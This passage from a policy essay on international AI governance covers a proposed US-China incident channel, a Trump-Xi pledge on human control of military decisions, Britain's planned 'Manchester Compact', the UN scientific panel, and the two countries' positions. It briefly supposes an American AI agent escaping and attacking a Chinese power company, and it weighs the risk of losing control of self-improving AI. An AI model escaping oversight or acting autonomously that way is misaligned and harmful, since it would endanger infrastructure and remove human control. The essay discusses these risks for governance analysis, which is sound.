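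The channel could be important despite its modest terms. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Honest reports of accidents would also give both governments some of the same evidence about *p*. But each may hesitate to admit a failure when doing so could help its rival, and neither would be obliged to report it.

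In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described is considerably broader. It is also the only one of these understandings that rules anything out, which gives some support to the argument that rivals will agree more readily on a narrow subject than on AI as a whole. But it restricts a use of AI rather than a level of capability, so it would apply to a crude targeting program and would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. Inspectors would also find it difficult to prove that a person had made a decision rather than merely approved the machine's recommendation.

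Britain wants something closer to a regime for the most advanced systems. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

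Burnham presents the compact as a response to AI that could build itself without human control, so its purpose is fairly close to the upper tier's. But its guardrails would suit a graduated regime, because openness and outside checks make sense for existing frontier models too. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and these may show whether any duties would apply only once AI systems start improving themselves.

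The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a sensible place to start, but it works by consensus, its declarations are not law, and it has no inspectors. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which could fill part of that gap. He would still need American support, or have to accept a compact without the country that has most of the leading laboratories.

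The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes the evidence each year, and the Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what to do. How useful the panel is will depend on whether governments that disagree about the danger believe its reports. The United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, may be hard to persuade.

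The Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. An agreement can therefore be legally binding without being able to stop a dangerous project.

### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. At the Shenzhen summit he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that AI had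 "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Bessent has given the most developed reason. He argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, a limit on both countries would require the United States to give up its advantage in return for a promise it could not yet verify. And if the danger comes mostly from criminals and hostile states, prosecutors and better defences may be more useful than a cap on American research.

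This position makes sense if *p* is small and the United States is well ahead, because in the two-state example a strong enough leader prefers a race. It is much weaker if *p* is large, because a lead does not protect a state from losing control of its own system. The administration has not published an estimate of that risk, and Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September. His agreement with Xi on military decisions shows that he will accept some international restraint when he thinks it will do little harm to the US position in the competition.

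China's stated position sounds more favourable to international rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes Xi at the White House saying that the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization, and China generally wants the UN to have a central role.

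But Xi also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", and China objects to American export controls on chips. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader and in trade that helps it catch up. Xi may still be sincere, since such a country can also fear losing control of AI. None of these public statements contains an agreement to limit training or an invitation for foreign inspectors to enter a Chinese laboratory. Trump even claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it is.

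The export controls complicate any later agreement. They slow China down, which gives it a reason to bargain, but they also push it to make its own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy. As more chips come from a Chinese supply chain, outsiders can learn less by counting Nvidia's sales. A government that hoped to verify a treaty through chip records would want to negotiate before that shift.

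Even a president willing to agree to an international limit would need the power to enforce it. If Trump agreed with Xi to a ceiling on training, he could not enforce it through the White House Accord, and Congress has passed no law designed to stop a training run. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that American companies would obey. Amodei's proposed legislation would give an American agency the power to stop training runs and put evaluators inside the laboratories. Those evaluators could later provide the evidence a foreign government would want. Such a law cannot stop a foreign rival, but an international limit would need one in each country that leads in AI.
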